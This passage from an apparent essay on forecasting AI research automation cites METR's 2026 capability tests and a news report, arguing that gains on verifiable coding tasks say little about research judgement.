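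The distinction also matters within AI research, where some tasks are much easier to check than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on some abilities remained exponential, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A forecaster who expects AI to automate research soon therefore needs evidence about judgement as well as coding, and past errors on coding benchmarks don't provide evidence about judgement.
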